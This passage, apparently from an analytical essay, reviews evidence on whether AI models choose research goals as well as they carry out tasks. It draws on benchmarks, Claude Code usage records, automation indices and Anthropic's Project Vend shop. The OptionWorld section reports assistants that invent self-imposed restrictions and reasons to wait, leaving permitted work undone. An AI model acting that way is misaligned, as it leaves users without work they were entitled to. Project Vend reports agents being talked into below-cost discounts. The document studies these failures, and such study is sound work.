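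The evidence for a gap between models and people is stronger. The 77% for researchers comes from 85 pairs on which the other researchers had a preference, so its standard error is about 4.6 points. Fable 5 trails the researchers by 17 points, roughly two and a half times the standard error of the difference, and most of the models are further behind.

The pairs are not independent, because they draw on only 50 proposals, four of which appear ten times each. A model that misjudges one of those four can get up to ten pairs wrong. Baig and colleagues also report results without these four proposals. On the remaining 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 9 points. Most of the other models scored below 50%. The benchmark is good evidence that a typical model of mid-2026 ranked these proposals worse than researchers did,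 but it is still unclear whether the best model was much worse.

### Where the models' preferences went wrong

Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' judgments. The probability assigned to a proposal shifted on average by about 4 percentage points for Fable 5 and by 25 for the most affected model. The published scores average over both orders, which removes the direct effect, but models with larger shifts still tended to score lower.

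The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its motivating question. Under the scoring guide, judges were not to dwell on this, because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. The models had this instruction but largely did not follow it, especially on the 18 of the 92 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, 42% of their written justifications rested mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% on pairs from different questions. When Fable 5 could see the question, it was right on only 31% of the same-question pairs, far below chance, but on 69% of the other 74, where researchers agreed with the labels 76% of the time. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs by 17 points on average, though that is only about three pairs, so the size of the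 effect is uncertain. An agent executing a task should focus on answering the question it was given, but doing so here made the models' judgments less accurate.

A model can also apparently have information that would improve its choice and give it almost no weight. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no relation to the models' own preferences, which followed each model's opinion of which proposal was more important. That opinion was only weakly related to the researchers' preferences.

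Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. The 12-point gain is promising, but it is only about 11 pairs and could easily be smaller on a larger test.

A reader of the forum post in which Baig and colleagues presented the benchmark objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to think, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. The ten-minute figure matches the timetable, which allowed researchers 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every fifteen proposals. Someone about to spend four months on one of these projects would take much longer to consider it and might well choose differently.

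### Preferences and outcomes

Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so the labels record which proposals people liked rather than which would have produced useful results. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the researchers looked for cases on which people agree and used agreement with people as the main measure. This is a reasonable choice in a field where much of the research concerns systems that don't exist yet. But a model with better judgment than the ten researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. One researcher set 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could also lose marks for not sharing that person's taste.

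Requiring a two-point difference also removes the close calls. On TASTE, a model has to distinguish a weak idea from a decent one, and only two of the 50 proposals had the top score. A research lead usually has to choose among several decent ideas with enough people for only one. The 77% for researchers probably overstates how often two experts would agree on that choice.

An earlier benchmark, *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models could predict from summaries how quickly papers gather citations. Leading models were quite bad at it. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citations are a flawed measure of a project's value. A modest paper on a fashionable topic, for example, can collect them quickly.

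Baig and colleagues also ran an informal trial under real conditions. In December 2025 they had an AI system write 40 proposals, picked the two they liked best, and entered them in the first round of selection for the fellowship without telling the selectors where they came from. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74, which is respectable for the model, though people had chosen which proposals to enter. The other was the least popular of the 74, which reflects less well on the judgment of the experienced researchers who had put it in their top two.

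### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well models decide what to try next, a decision researchers make many times a day, whereas they choose a project only a few times a year. The test used 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour while working on a problem such as a training run that kept crashing. The sessions date from January to March 2026. Each tested model received only the work from before the detour, but the Claude model that judged the suggestions could see how the session ended. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of the moments (about 66) and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64% (about 83).

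Because of how the moments were chosen, we can't conclude that Mythos Preview now picks better next steps than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a person and a model are equally good, and each independently picks a poor step one time in five. If we keep only the moments at which the person picked a poor step, the model will have picked a good one at 80% of them, so it will appear to be better than the person even though it isn't.

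Anthropic says plainly that this is not a like-for-like comparison. Its check on moments where the researcher's step was already strong, which the models won only about 20% of the time, gives a rough idea of what a fairer one might show. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, and a share d of them were detours, the model's overall win rate would be

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

This reaches 50% when d is about 0.68, so the model would win more than half the time only if the researchers were going off course at more than about two moments in three. If they went off course at one in five, it would win about 29% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic reports the 20% for the models combined and most real moments are probably neither clear detours nor clearly strong.

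The test is more useful for comparing models. All of them faced the same moments and the same human choices, so the rise from 51% to 64% probably reflects better suggestions. Even if we treat the two results as separate samples, the difference is about twice its standard error.

The judge remains a weak point. It evidently doesn't just prefer text written by Claude, since the suggestions lost most of the time against strong human steps. But it knew how each session had ended, so it will favor a suggestion that happens to resemble the eventual solution, whether or not the model had good grounds for it. Nobody tried the suggestions, either, so some of the winning ones might have led to detours of their own.

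### Whole projects, with and without a score

Two studies gave agents an entire research project, and the results could hardly be more different.

In Anthropic's weak-supervision project of April 2026, the agents worked towards a single score, the share of the performance gap that they had closed:

(result − weak supervisor alone) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor alone)

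In a hypothetical case where the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%, a result of 70% closes half the gap. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the two researchers the agents outscored had spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier work. The agents then had five more days, which cost about $18,000.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concludes that automating "this kind of research" is already practical. That conclusion is limited to research of this kind, where an agent gets a score soon after trying each idea. An agent with poor judgment about which ideas are promising can try many and keep the ones that raise the score. Anthropic has since used the same approach on ten other problems, including deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to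 flatter and agree with its users). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that the best of the agents' methods significantly reduced each problem. The scores again came from public benchmarks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave their agents no such number. They obtained the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question concerned the personas that language models take on and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it was prepared for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional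 computing credit to write a paper good enough for the conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

The agents repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Humans helped only with logistics and a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

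The agents' mistakes were mostly bad decisions. The agents began with sensible hypotheses that resembled the human authors' first ideas, then discarded them after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent with the question about personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and, with more than a hundred hours left, decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

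After dropping good ideas too early, the agents kept working on weak papers for too long. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and the built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts later raised, along with many minor ones. The agents gave serious and trivial objections similar weight, and mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, although both had more than half of their model budget left. Anthropic's staff report a very similar problem with Claude, which they say is weak at recognising when an approach has reached a dead end.

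Some of the failures had nothing to do with judgment. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, though the agents knew about the limit, and the prose was so dense that the researchers had to ask for a rewrite before they could send the papers to the graders.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case their setup was to blame. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, and had little left to test the best ones properly. It did find and use a real shifted dataset, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

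Two papers are a small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves by other methods. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But they published the reviews, so others can check how serious the objections were. Complaints about hand-picked data, and about conclusions that six failed attempts don't support, also depend little on taste.

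A more important limitation is that no person attempted the questions in six days, and the original research took months. A good researcher with a week might also have produced something that NeurIPS would reject, so the grades measure how far the agents fell short of a conference paper, not of a person with the same time.

| | Anthropic's project | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | Researchers | Researchers |
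| Feedback during the work | A numerical score for each attempt | AI reviews and the agent's own judgment |
| Resources | Parallel agents, 800 hours in total, about $18,000 | One lead agent per question, six days, up to $3,000 for the model, plus computing |
| Standard of success | Beat two researchers on the score | Satisfy the authors of the original paper |
| Result | 97%, against 23% for people | 2 and 1 out of 6 |

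Much of the contrast is probably because agents do well when somebody has defined success and badly when they have to define it themselves. But the two studies also differed in subject, budget, number of agents, software and standard of success, and any of these could account for some of the difference. The 23% that two people reached in a week is a much lower bar than a paper at a leading conference. A cleaner experiment would give the same agents the same question and budget, but provide a numerical score to only half of them. The question about tables would suit this experiment well because it is easy to score whether a detector flags shifted data.

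The comparison doesn't test the choice of question, because people made that choice in both cases. Kirgis and colleagues left the agents a smaller set of decisions about goals: what would count as an answer, how much evidence was enough, and when to give up on an approach. The run logs from their study are more informative than the contrast with Anthropic's project, because they show that the same agents could do the engineering but made these decisions poorly in the same week.

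### Noticing, judging and acting in time

In all of these tests, the model is told what it has to decide. In ordinary work, a person often has to notice that there is something to decide. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by simulating a personal assistant's work. Each of its eight worlds runs for 60 days and contains 24 problems in areas such as housing, insurance and family care. The assistant receives broad responsibilities and a stream of events and records, but no list of problems. In one case, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although the bank has already recorded the payment. The assistant has to spot the conflict, contact both parties and get the user's approval for a fix before a deadline.

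Zhang and colleagues recorded how far the assistant got on each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems on which it reached each stage, averaged over three runs.

| System | Opened a relevant source | Identified the problem | Judged it in time, on enough evidence | Took an accepted action | Secured the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85 | 81 | 78 | 69 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97 | 86 | 78 | 57 | 48 |
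| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85 | 60 | 55 | 41 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 81 | 63 | 54 | 41 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88 | 56 | 48 | 38 | 31 |
| Grok 4.6 | 87 | 59 | 50 | 28 | 24 |

The systems failed at different stages. Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed most often at the second stage, where they opened a relevant source but did not identify what was wrong. Grok 4.6 noticed problems about as well as they did, but acted on only just over half of those it had judged correctly and in time. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same number of problems in time, but Astra resolved far more because it followed through on nearly nine in ten. Astra ran in different agent software from the other five systems, which may account for part of its lead.

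Missing information explains only some of this. In about half of all failures, the assistant had all the main facts before the deadline. In others, it invented a reason to wait. When an office rejected Qwen's request for a rent review because the evidence did not match the procedure, Qwen guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to retry once it arrived. Five days later, it was still waiting for that record, which nobody had asked for. Such self-imposed restrictions were the main problem in 19% of the failures that Zhang and colleagues classified.

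They tested one such mistake directly by giving an older Qwen model a false note that it must not contact anyone. With this note, the model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts. After the researchers corrected the note to allow questions but not commitments, it made the inquiry in all 60. It never tried to contact anyone when contact really was forbidden. An assistant that respects the limits of its authority can therefore still do badly because it misunderstands what those limits are.

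Some systems also had trouble recognising that a job was finished. The five that shared the same software made 106 attempts to repeat operations that had already gone through, most of them by Gemini.

*OptionWorld* covers the start of goal choice, noticing that something needs doing, better than the other tests do. It is a weaker test of priorities, because the designers chose in advance which 24 problems in each world deserved attention. The later stages mix judgment with execution. Zhang and colleagues report no results for people, so we don't know whether 62% is poor. A conscientious person with the same records and daily action limits might resolve nearly all of the problems or miss a third of them too.

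### What a sound test needs

To measure goal choice properly, a tester has to pick the occasion without knowing how it turned out, and record the choice before anyone knows the outcome. Anthropic's models suggested a next step without seeing the rest of the session, but Anthropic had selected the moments for the way they turned out, so the test met only the second condition. Picking moments at random from the same sessions would have taken little extra effort and would have allowed a direct comparison with people.

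The people in that comparison need the same information, time and budget as the model. A researcher often knows things that aren't in the record, such as what a colleague tried last year, and a model may choose worse only because it lacks this knowledge. It would be useful to run the comparison both with and without giving the model this knowledge, since a company deciding whether to hand over a choice can often supply it.

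The hardest requirement is following up the outcomes of all the options, including those nobody favoured. If a laboratory runs only the projects its researchers chose, it never learns whether the model was right about the others. Carrying out all 50 proposals in TASTE at the fellowship's scale, with two people working on each for four months, would take 400 person-months. Computing would cost $3 million, at $15,000 a month for each project. Somebody would then have to judge which results were worth having, preferably without knowing who had favoured which project.

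This is more practical with smaller decisions. A team could write down which experiment its researchers would run next and which one the model would run, carry out both along with a few chosen at random, and have hundreds of outcomes within weeks. But when a project's aim is fixed, choosing the next experiment is mostly a choice of method. A team plans only four quarters a year, so it collects outcomes most slowly for the decisions that matter most.

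## Who decides when agents do real work

In a controlled test, the tester chooses which decisions a model faces, but at work people and agents divide the decisions between them. Companies now keep records detailed enough to show how they divide them. These records cover far more cases than any benchmark, but they are harder to interpret because a person may keep a decision for reasons other than being better at making it.

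### Planning and execution in Claude Code

The largest set of records comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In each turn of a session, the person writes a prompt and the agent takes a series of actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command. A typical session has about four turns. Each prompt leads to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

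To find out who was deciding, the researchers had a model read each transcript and list every meaningful decision in it. The model sorted these into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and in what language, and which commands to run). It then credited each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how.

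The planning figure mixes goal choice with some method choice, because "which approach to take" is usually decided after the goal is fixed. Suppose half of all planning decisions were about the approach. People could then have made 70% of planning decisions by making every goal choice and 40% of the approach choices, or by making every approach choice and only 40% of the goal choices. The first is much more plausible, since a session normally starts with a person's request. But Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions, and some of those were presumably about what counts as done, which people often leave unsaid.

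The execution figure may also include some choices about goals. Picking a programming language counts as execution here, although a team may have to keep using it for years, as with the software library that forty later pages came to depend on. The count also gives every decision equal weight, but if a person makes one planning decision out of ten, it may be the only one that matters.

It is also hard to check whether the model credited decisions to the right party. Anthropic compared some of its classifications with automatic records of each session, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This supports the labels for type of work, but you can't tell from a log of changed lines whose idea the change was. The researchers also excluded non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person exchanging messages with it. They describe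 this as a substantial share of activity, and Claude probably makes more of the decisions there.

Claude took more actions per prompt in sessions where it made more of the decisions. It took about eight actions per prompt when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

### Why people keep the planning

The 70% doesn't measure how far models lag behind people in planning, because people may make those decisions simply because the work is for them. Similarly, a taxi passenger decides the destination but little of the route. The passenger chooses the destination because the trip is for them, so their choice isn't evidence of how well the driver would choose one.

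Claude Code has the same arrangement built in. An interactive session starts when a person types a request, so the person makes at least one planning decision before the agent can do anything. Even if a new model chose goals perfectly, people would still start sessions by stating what they wanted, and the 70% might barely change.

Permission also affects who decides. A company may require an engineer to approve every change to its payment system, whichever model wrote it. Habit has an effect too, though it is harder to see. Someone who learned to work with a weak model in 2024 may still spell out each step for a strong one in 2026, and the classifier will count those steps as the person's.

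The figures for Claude are just as ambiguous, because when Claude makes a planning decision, the person may have handed it over on purpose or may not have noticed there was anything to decide. An engineer who asks for a sign-up form and says nothing about passwords leaves Claude to choose how strong they must be. This counts as a decision by Claude, although nobody judged that Claude was ready to make it.

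The division of labour is therefore good evidence about who decides, but only indirect evidence about ability. Comparing outcomes would tell us more about ability. If sessions in which Claude did most of the planning ended as well as similar sessions in which the person did, that would suggest people keep much of the planning out of habit. But people probably hand over planning when the job is easy or the stakes are low, so a fair comparison would have to assign the planning at random.

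### What a knowledgeable user adds

The study has better evidence that the person's contribution matters. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating is separate from coding skill, so an accountant who has never used Python can still rate as an expert by telling Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

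| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Success with hard evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| Abandoned, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates come from comparing sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the person's broad occupational group. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. Being a programmer made much less difference. Among sessions that produced code, there was hard evidence of success in 34% of those by people in software jobs and 29% of those by everyone else.

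Experts also got more work out of each prompt, about twelve actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Much of that gap comes from the kind of work they do. When Anthropic controlled for the type of task, its value, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with well over 100% more in the raw figures.

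Two of the three signals of expertise, framing a request precisely and knowing what to verify, are closely related to choosing a goal, because someone who does both has decided what counts as done. So the results suggest that agents do better when the person makes those decisions well, as one would expect if agents couldn't fully make up for a vague goal.

The study has a circularity problem, though, because it uses the same transcript to rate the user's expertise and to judge whether the session succeeded. If Claude misunderstands a request and the session goes badly, the user may look vague in hindsight, and a session that runs smoothly may make an ordinary user look precise. The study also compares users with one another, not with Claude. A novice's unclear goal may hurt a session even if Claude could have chosen a better goal, because Claude was trying to do what the novice asked. Anthropic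 suggests watching whether the advantage of expertise shrinks over time, which would be a sign that models had begun to supply the judgment users now bring.

### Rating the work of an AI laboratory

Companies that build AI have a particular reason to ask who decides, because a model that chose its own research goals could direct the development of its successor. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Denain, Kwon and Ho, Epoch AI, June 2026) proposes a way to keep track of this. It is named after O\*NET, a database that lists the tasks and skills in about 1,000 American jobs. O\*NET's own entry for computer scientists is too broad to be useful here. One listed task is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

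Epoch AI's version splits AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue, and where to put resources
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications
- **Build:** code and datasets
- **Run:** training, evaluation, hardware, and serving models to users
- **Analyze:** experiments, models, and outside work
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback and decisions

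Denain and colleagues split a task in two whenever AI might automate one part long before the other. They took extra care over tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe.

"Decide" roughly matches goal choice, while most of "Build" and "Run" is execution and method. Some judgments fall outside "Decide". Watching a training run belongs to "Run", but an engineer who sees it going wrong may have to judge whether it is still worth the compute. Deciding which results to trust comes under "Analyze".

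Each task also gets a rating for how far current AI automates it.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the calls and join the pieces together |
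| AL4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. Its scale also combines how much of the work AI does with how much control people keep. Up to AL4, a person approves the result, so a company that requires approval can never report AL5, however capable its models are.

The scale is especially hard to apply to "Decide". Suppose a manager asks an agent which of six projects to drop, and the agent reads the results, compares the costs and recommends one. If the manager approves, the task is rated AL4, because the agent has done most of it from a high-level request. The rating is the same whether the manager weighed the recommendation for a week or accepted it in ten seconds, although in the second case the agent has in effect made the decision.

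### From under 1% to 26%

Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own research. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, introduces a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which draws on internal work records, including Slack messages. The share of AI research and development that Claude led, meaning work at AL4, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Raj's *AI is now building AI* adds that more than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, where people still make the decisions.

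The rise is steep, but counting tasks above a threshold can exaggerate it. A task that moves from the top of AL3 to the bottom of AL4 may involve nearly the same work with slightly looser direction, yet it counts fully toward the 26%. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all into AL4. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends on how Claude interprets other people's messages about Claude's work. Having an outside group rate a random sample of the same tasks would show how much this affects the result.

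Even if the ratings are right, the 26% mostly reflects execution and method, because a person still supplies the request at AL4. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at AL5 could identify a problem, work out what needed doing, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. So for most kinds of work, AI chooses the problem only at AL5, the one level Anthropic hasn't reached anywhere. A company could move from 26% to 100% at AL4 with people still choosing every problem.

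The small size of the "Decide" category also limits what an overall percentage can show. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes setting direction as a single-digit fraction of the work. If the index weights tasks by how much work they involve, AI could lead more than 90% of research and development without leading any decisions about its direction. A separate figure for each of the six categories would be much more useful than the total for judging who decides.

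METR later investigated Anthropic from the outside, though it did not measure the index again. According to The Indian Express, the investigators estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and they attribute most of the acceleration to AI. Researchers still used the models mostly as assistants, so Anthropic's development could evidently speed up a good deal without the company letting the models choose goals. The investigators also saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Those signs are hard to judge because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

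*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 there were six hours of interactive agent work for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment, and put less weight on technical expertise and implementation. This suggests that the company expects to need these qualities from people. It doesn't show that people are better than agents in these respects, though managers who hire on that basis presumably think so.

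Wilmers and colleagues also estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so many of the smaller decisions in that output must go unread. An agent at AL4 works under supervision, but nobody can supervise every choice it makes when it produces that much.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes a similar division in the company's own research. OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research goals, choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.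 OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision.

The word "intern" suits the definition, because an intern normally gets tasks that somebody else has chosen. Kirgis and colleagues observed agents that did the engineering well but judged badly when to drop an idea and how much evidence was enough. Those projects were not well-defined tasks in OpenAI's sense, so OpenAI's claim and these findings could both be true of the same model.

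OpenAI also used Epoch AI's six categories to sort the text its coding agents produced between January and August 2026. Every category grew, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text. The amount of text is a poor measure of how much agents decide, because dropping a project takes one sentence while carrying one out takes thousands of lines of code. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. Counting decisions, as the Claude Code study did, is a better approach despite its flaws.

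The post's figures on human help are more useful. OpenAI used a model to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, counting only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But in the last six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

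This needn't mean that agents handle each hour of a long task worse than each hour of a short one, because a longer task gives more occasions to step in. Suppose interventions come at random at a steady rate r for each hour of work, measured in human time. The chance that a task of t hours needs at least one is

1 − e^(−rt)

A six-hour task has an even chance of needing at least one intervention when r is about 0.116, or one intervention in roughly nine hours of human-equivalent work. At that rate, about 21% of two-hour tasks and 84% of sixteen-hour tasks would need one. These figures are only a rough guide, because real interventions probably cluster around the harder parts of a task. Still, they show that an agent can need help rarely and yet need it on most long tasks.

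A count of the interventions doesn't show what kind they were, which matters more here. A researcher who repairs a broken file path is helping with execution, while one who says that the experiment no longer makes sense is making a choice about goals. If most interventions were choices about goals, they would support the claim that agents lag in deciding, but if most were repairs, they would count against the claim that agents execute well.

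### Comparing this with Anthropic's 76%

OpenAI's result looks much less favourable than Anthropic's success rate of 76% on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. If over half of OpenAI's successes needed help, then fewer than half of all its tasks can have succeeded without it, whatever the overall success rate was.

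Several differences make the gap smaller than it looks. OpenAI's figure covers six months, while Anthropic's is for a single month at the end of a steep rise. Anthropic's rate had been 26% six months earlier, so if it climbed steadily, it averaged about 51% over that period. An intervention also isn't always a correction, since an engineer may just be answering Claude's question about which server to use.

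The two companies also sort tasks differently. OpenAI groups them by how long a person would need, while Anthropic's top tier consists of problems without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Some of those problems take only an hour, which leaves less time for anything to go wrong.

Novices in the Claude Code study succeeded at least partially in 77% of sessions but with hard evidence in only 15%, which shows how much the standard of success matters. Anyone comparing success rates from two companies should expect differences of that size from the definitions alone. At both companies, a model judged the outcomes and the engineers chose which jobs to hand over. If engineers learn which problems suit an agent, the success rate rises without any change in the model, but it falls if they respond to better models by handing over harder problems. Anthropic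 warns that changes in workload can move the figures in the short term.

The 76% is still impressive, and it is good evidence about method choice. Finding out why thousands of training jobs are crashing, for example, requires an agent to form explanations, choose tests and recognise when it has the answer. The figure is weaker evidence about goal choice, because the judge asked whether Claude had succeeded at the user's task. If an engineer spent a day having Claude repair a tool nobody needed, and the repair worked, the session would still count as a success.

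### A shop run by an agent

Companies seldom let an agent make its own choices for long, so there are few chances to observe how well it chooses. Anthropic's Project Vend is an exception. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius was supposed to make a profit, and it decided what to stock, what to charge and which customers' requests to pursue. People did the physical work. Being told to make a profit leaves open most of how to run a shop, so many of these decisions were close to choosing goals.

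In the first phase in 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had better tools for tracking stock and customers, and the business had branches in other cities. The business largely stopped losing money.

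Anthropic had also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to keep Claudius to its targets. Discounts fell by about 80%. But when Claudius asked permission to be lenient with a customer, Seymour agreed about eight times as often as it refused, and Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite Seymour. It helped more to require Claudius to look up a new product's price and delivery time before quoting for it, which made its offers less generous and more realistic.

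Both agents were still easily drawn to bad ideas. When an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were enthusiastic, and neither considered whether an office snack shop needed the onions. They stayed enthusiastic until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

The second phase used models from 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how well Claude Fable 5.1 would run the shop. The customers were unusual because many worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the shopkeeper, and no person ran the same shop for comparison. Project Vend adds to the usage records by showing how an agent fails once it has permission to choose. Claudius could find suppliers and take orders, but it got into trouble mainly over which requests to refuse. That kind of mistake can't appear in most coding sessions,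 because the person has already decided that the request is worth carrying out.

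## Why deciding might lag behind doing, and whether the lag will last

If models are worse at choosing goals than at carrying out tasks, the cause might be how developers train them, what they don't know, or the nature of the choices. The cause could affect how long the lag lasts, because a developer can change a training method more easily than the nature of a choice. Choosing goals is hard for people too, so a good explanation also has to show why models are worse at it than skilled people.

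### Training rewards what a test can check

The most common explanation attributes the lag to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers use many checkable tasks because software can score them easily. The explanation assumes that models improve mainly at what they are rewarded for, that tests can rarely score a choice of goal, and that skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to choosing goals.

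There is good evidence that models improve at what they are rewarded for. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes further training of the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model had to make a requested change to real code, and hidden tests checked that the change worked and broke nothing else. The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points, and the behaviours that changed were ones the tasks and reward favoured. Because those 1,000 tasks always included a change request, they gave the model no practice at deciding whether a change was worth making.

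A quarterly plan is much harder to score. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that an open-ended request can have several valid answers, each satisfying only part of it, so a single pass-or-fail criterion can't capture success.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether skill carries over. It compares rewards from a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct, with rewards from a reward model, which scores how good the answer seems. With a verifier, gains on open-ended work levelled off regardless of the training prompts. With a reward model, they grew as the prompts became more open-ended. Training on chat prompts with a reward model also improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. This supports the explanation, but it also suggests that a different reward would fix much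 of the problem. The experiments covered only single replies without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to work such as planning research.

This explanation would be doubtful if a model trained only on checkable tasks became as good at choosing goals as at carrying them out, or if rewarding good judgment directly made no difference. There is already a large experiment on the effect of rewarding judgment directly.

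In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) turned judgment into a task with checkable answers. From 2.1 million papers, they made 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise.

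| Test for Qwen3-30B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same period as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025, after the training data ends | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Higher peer-review score at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Physics papers, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |

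The model saw each pair of papers in both orders and had to choose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The improvement also held when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same faculty member, or papers on very similar topics, so the model had not just learned which topics are popular.

This is strong evidence that models can learn to predict how a research community will receive a paper. It is weaker evidence about choosing research, because citations are as imperfect a measure of value here as in *TastyBench*, and every paper in the set describes finished work.

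### Outcomes that come late and only once

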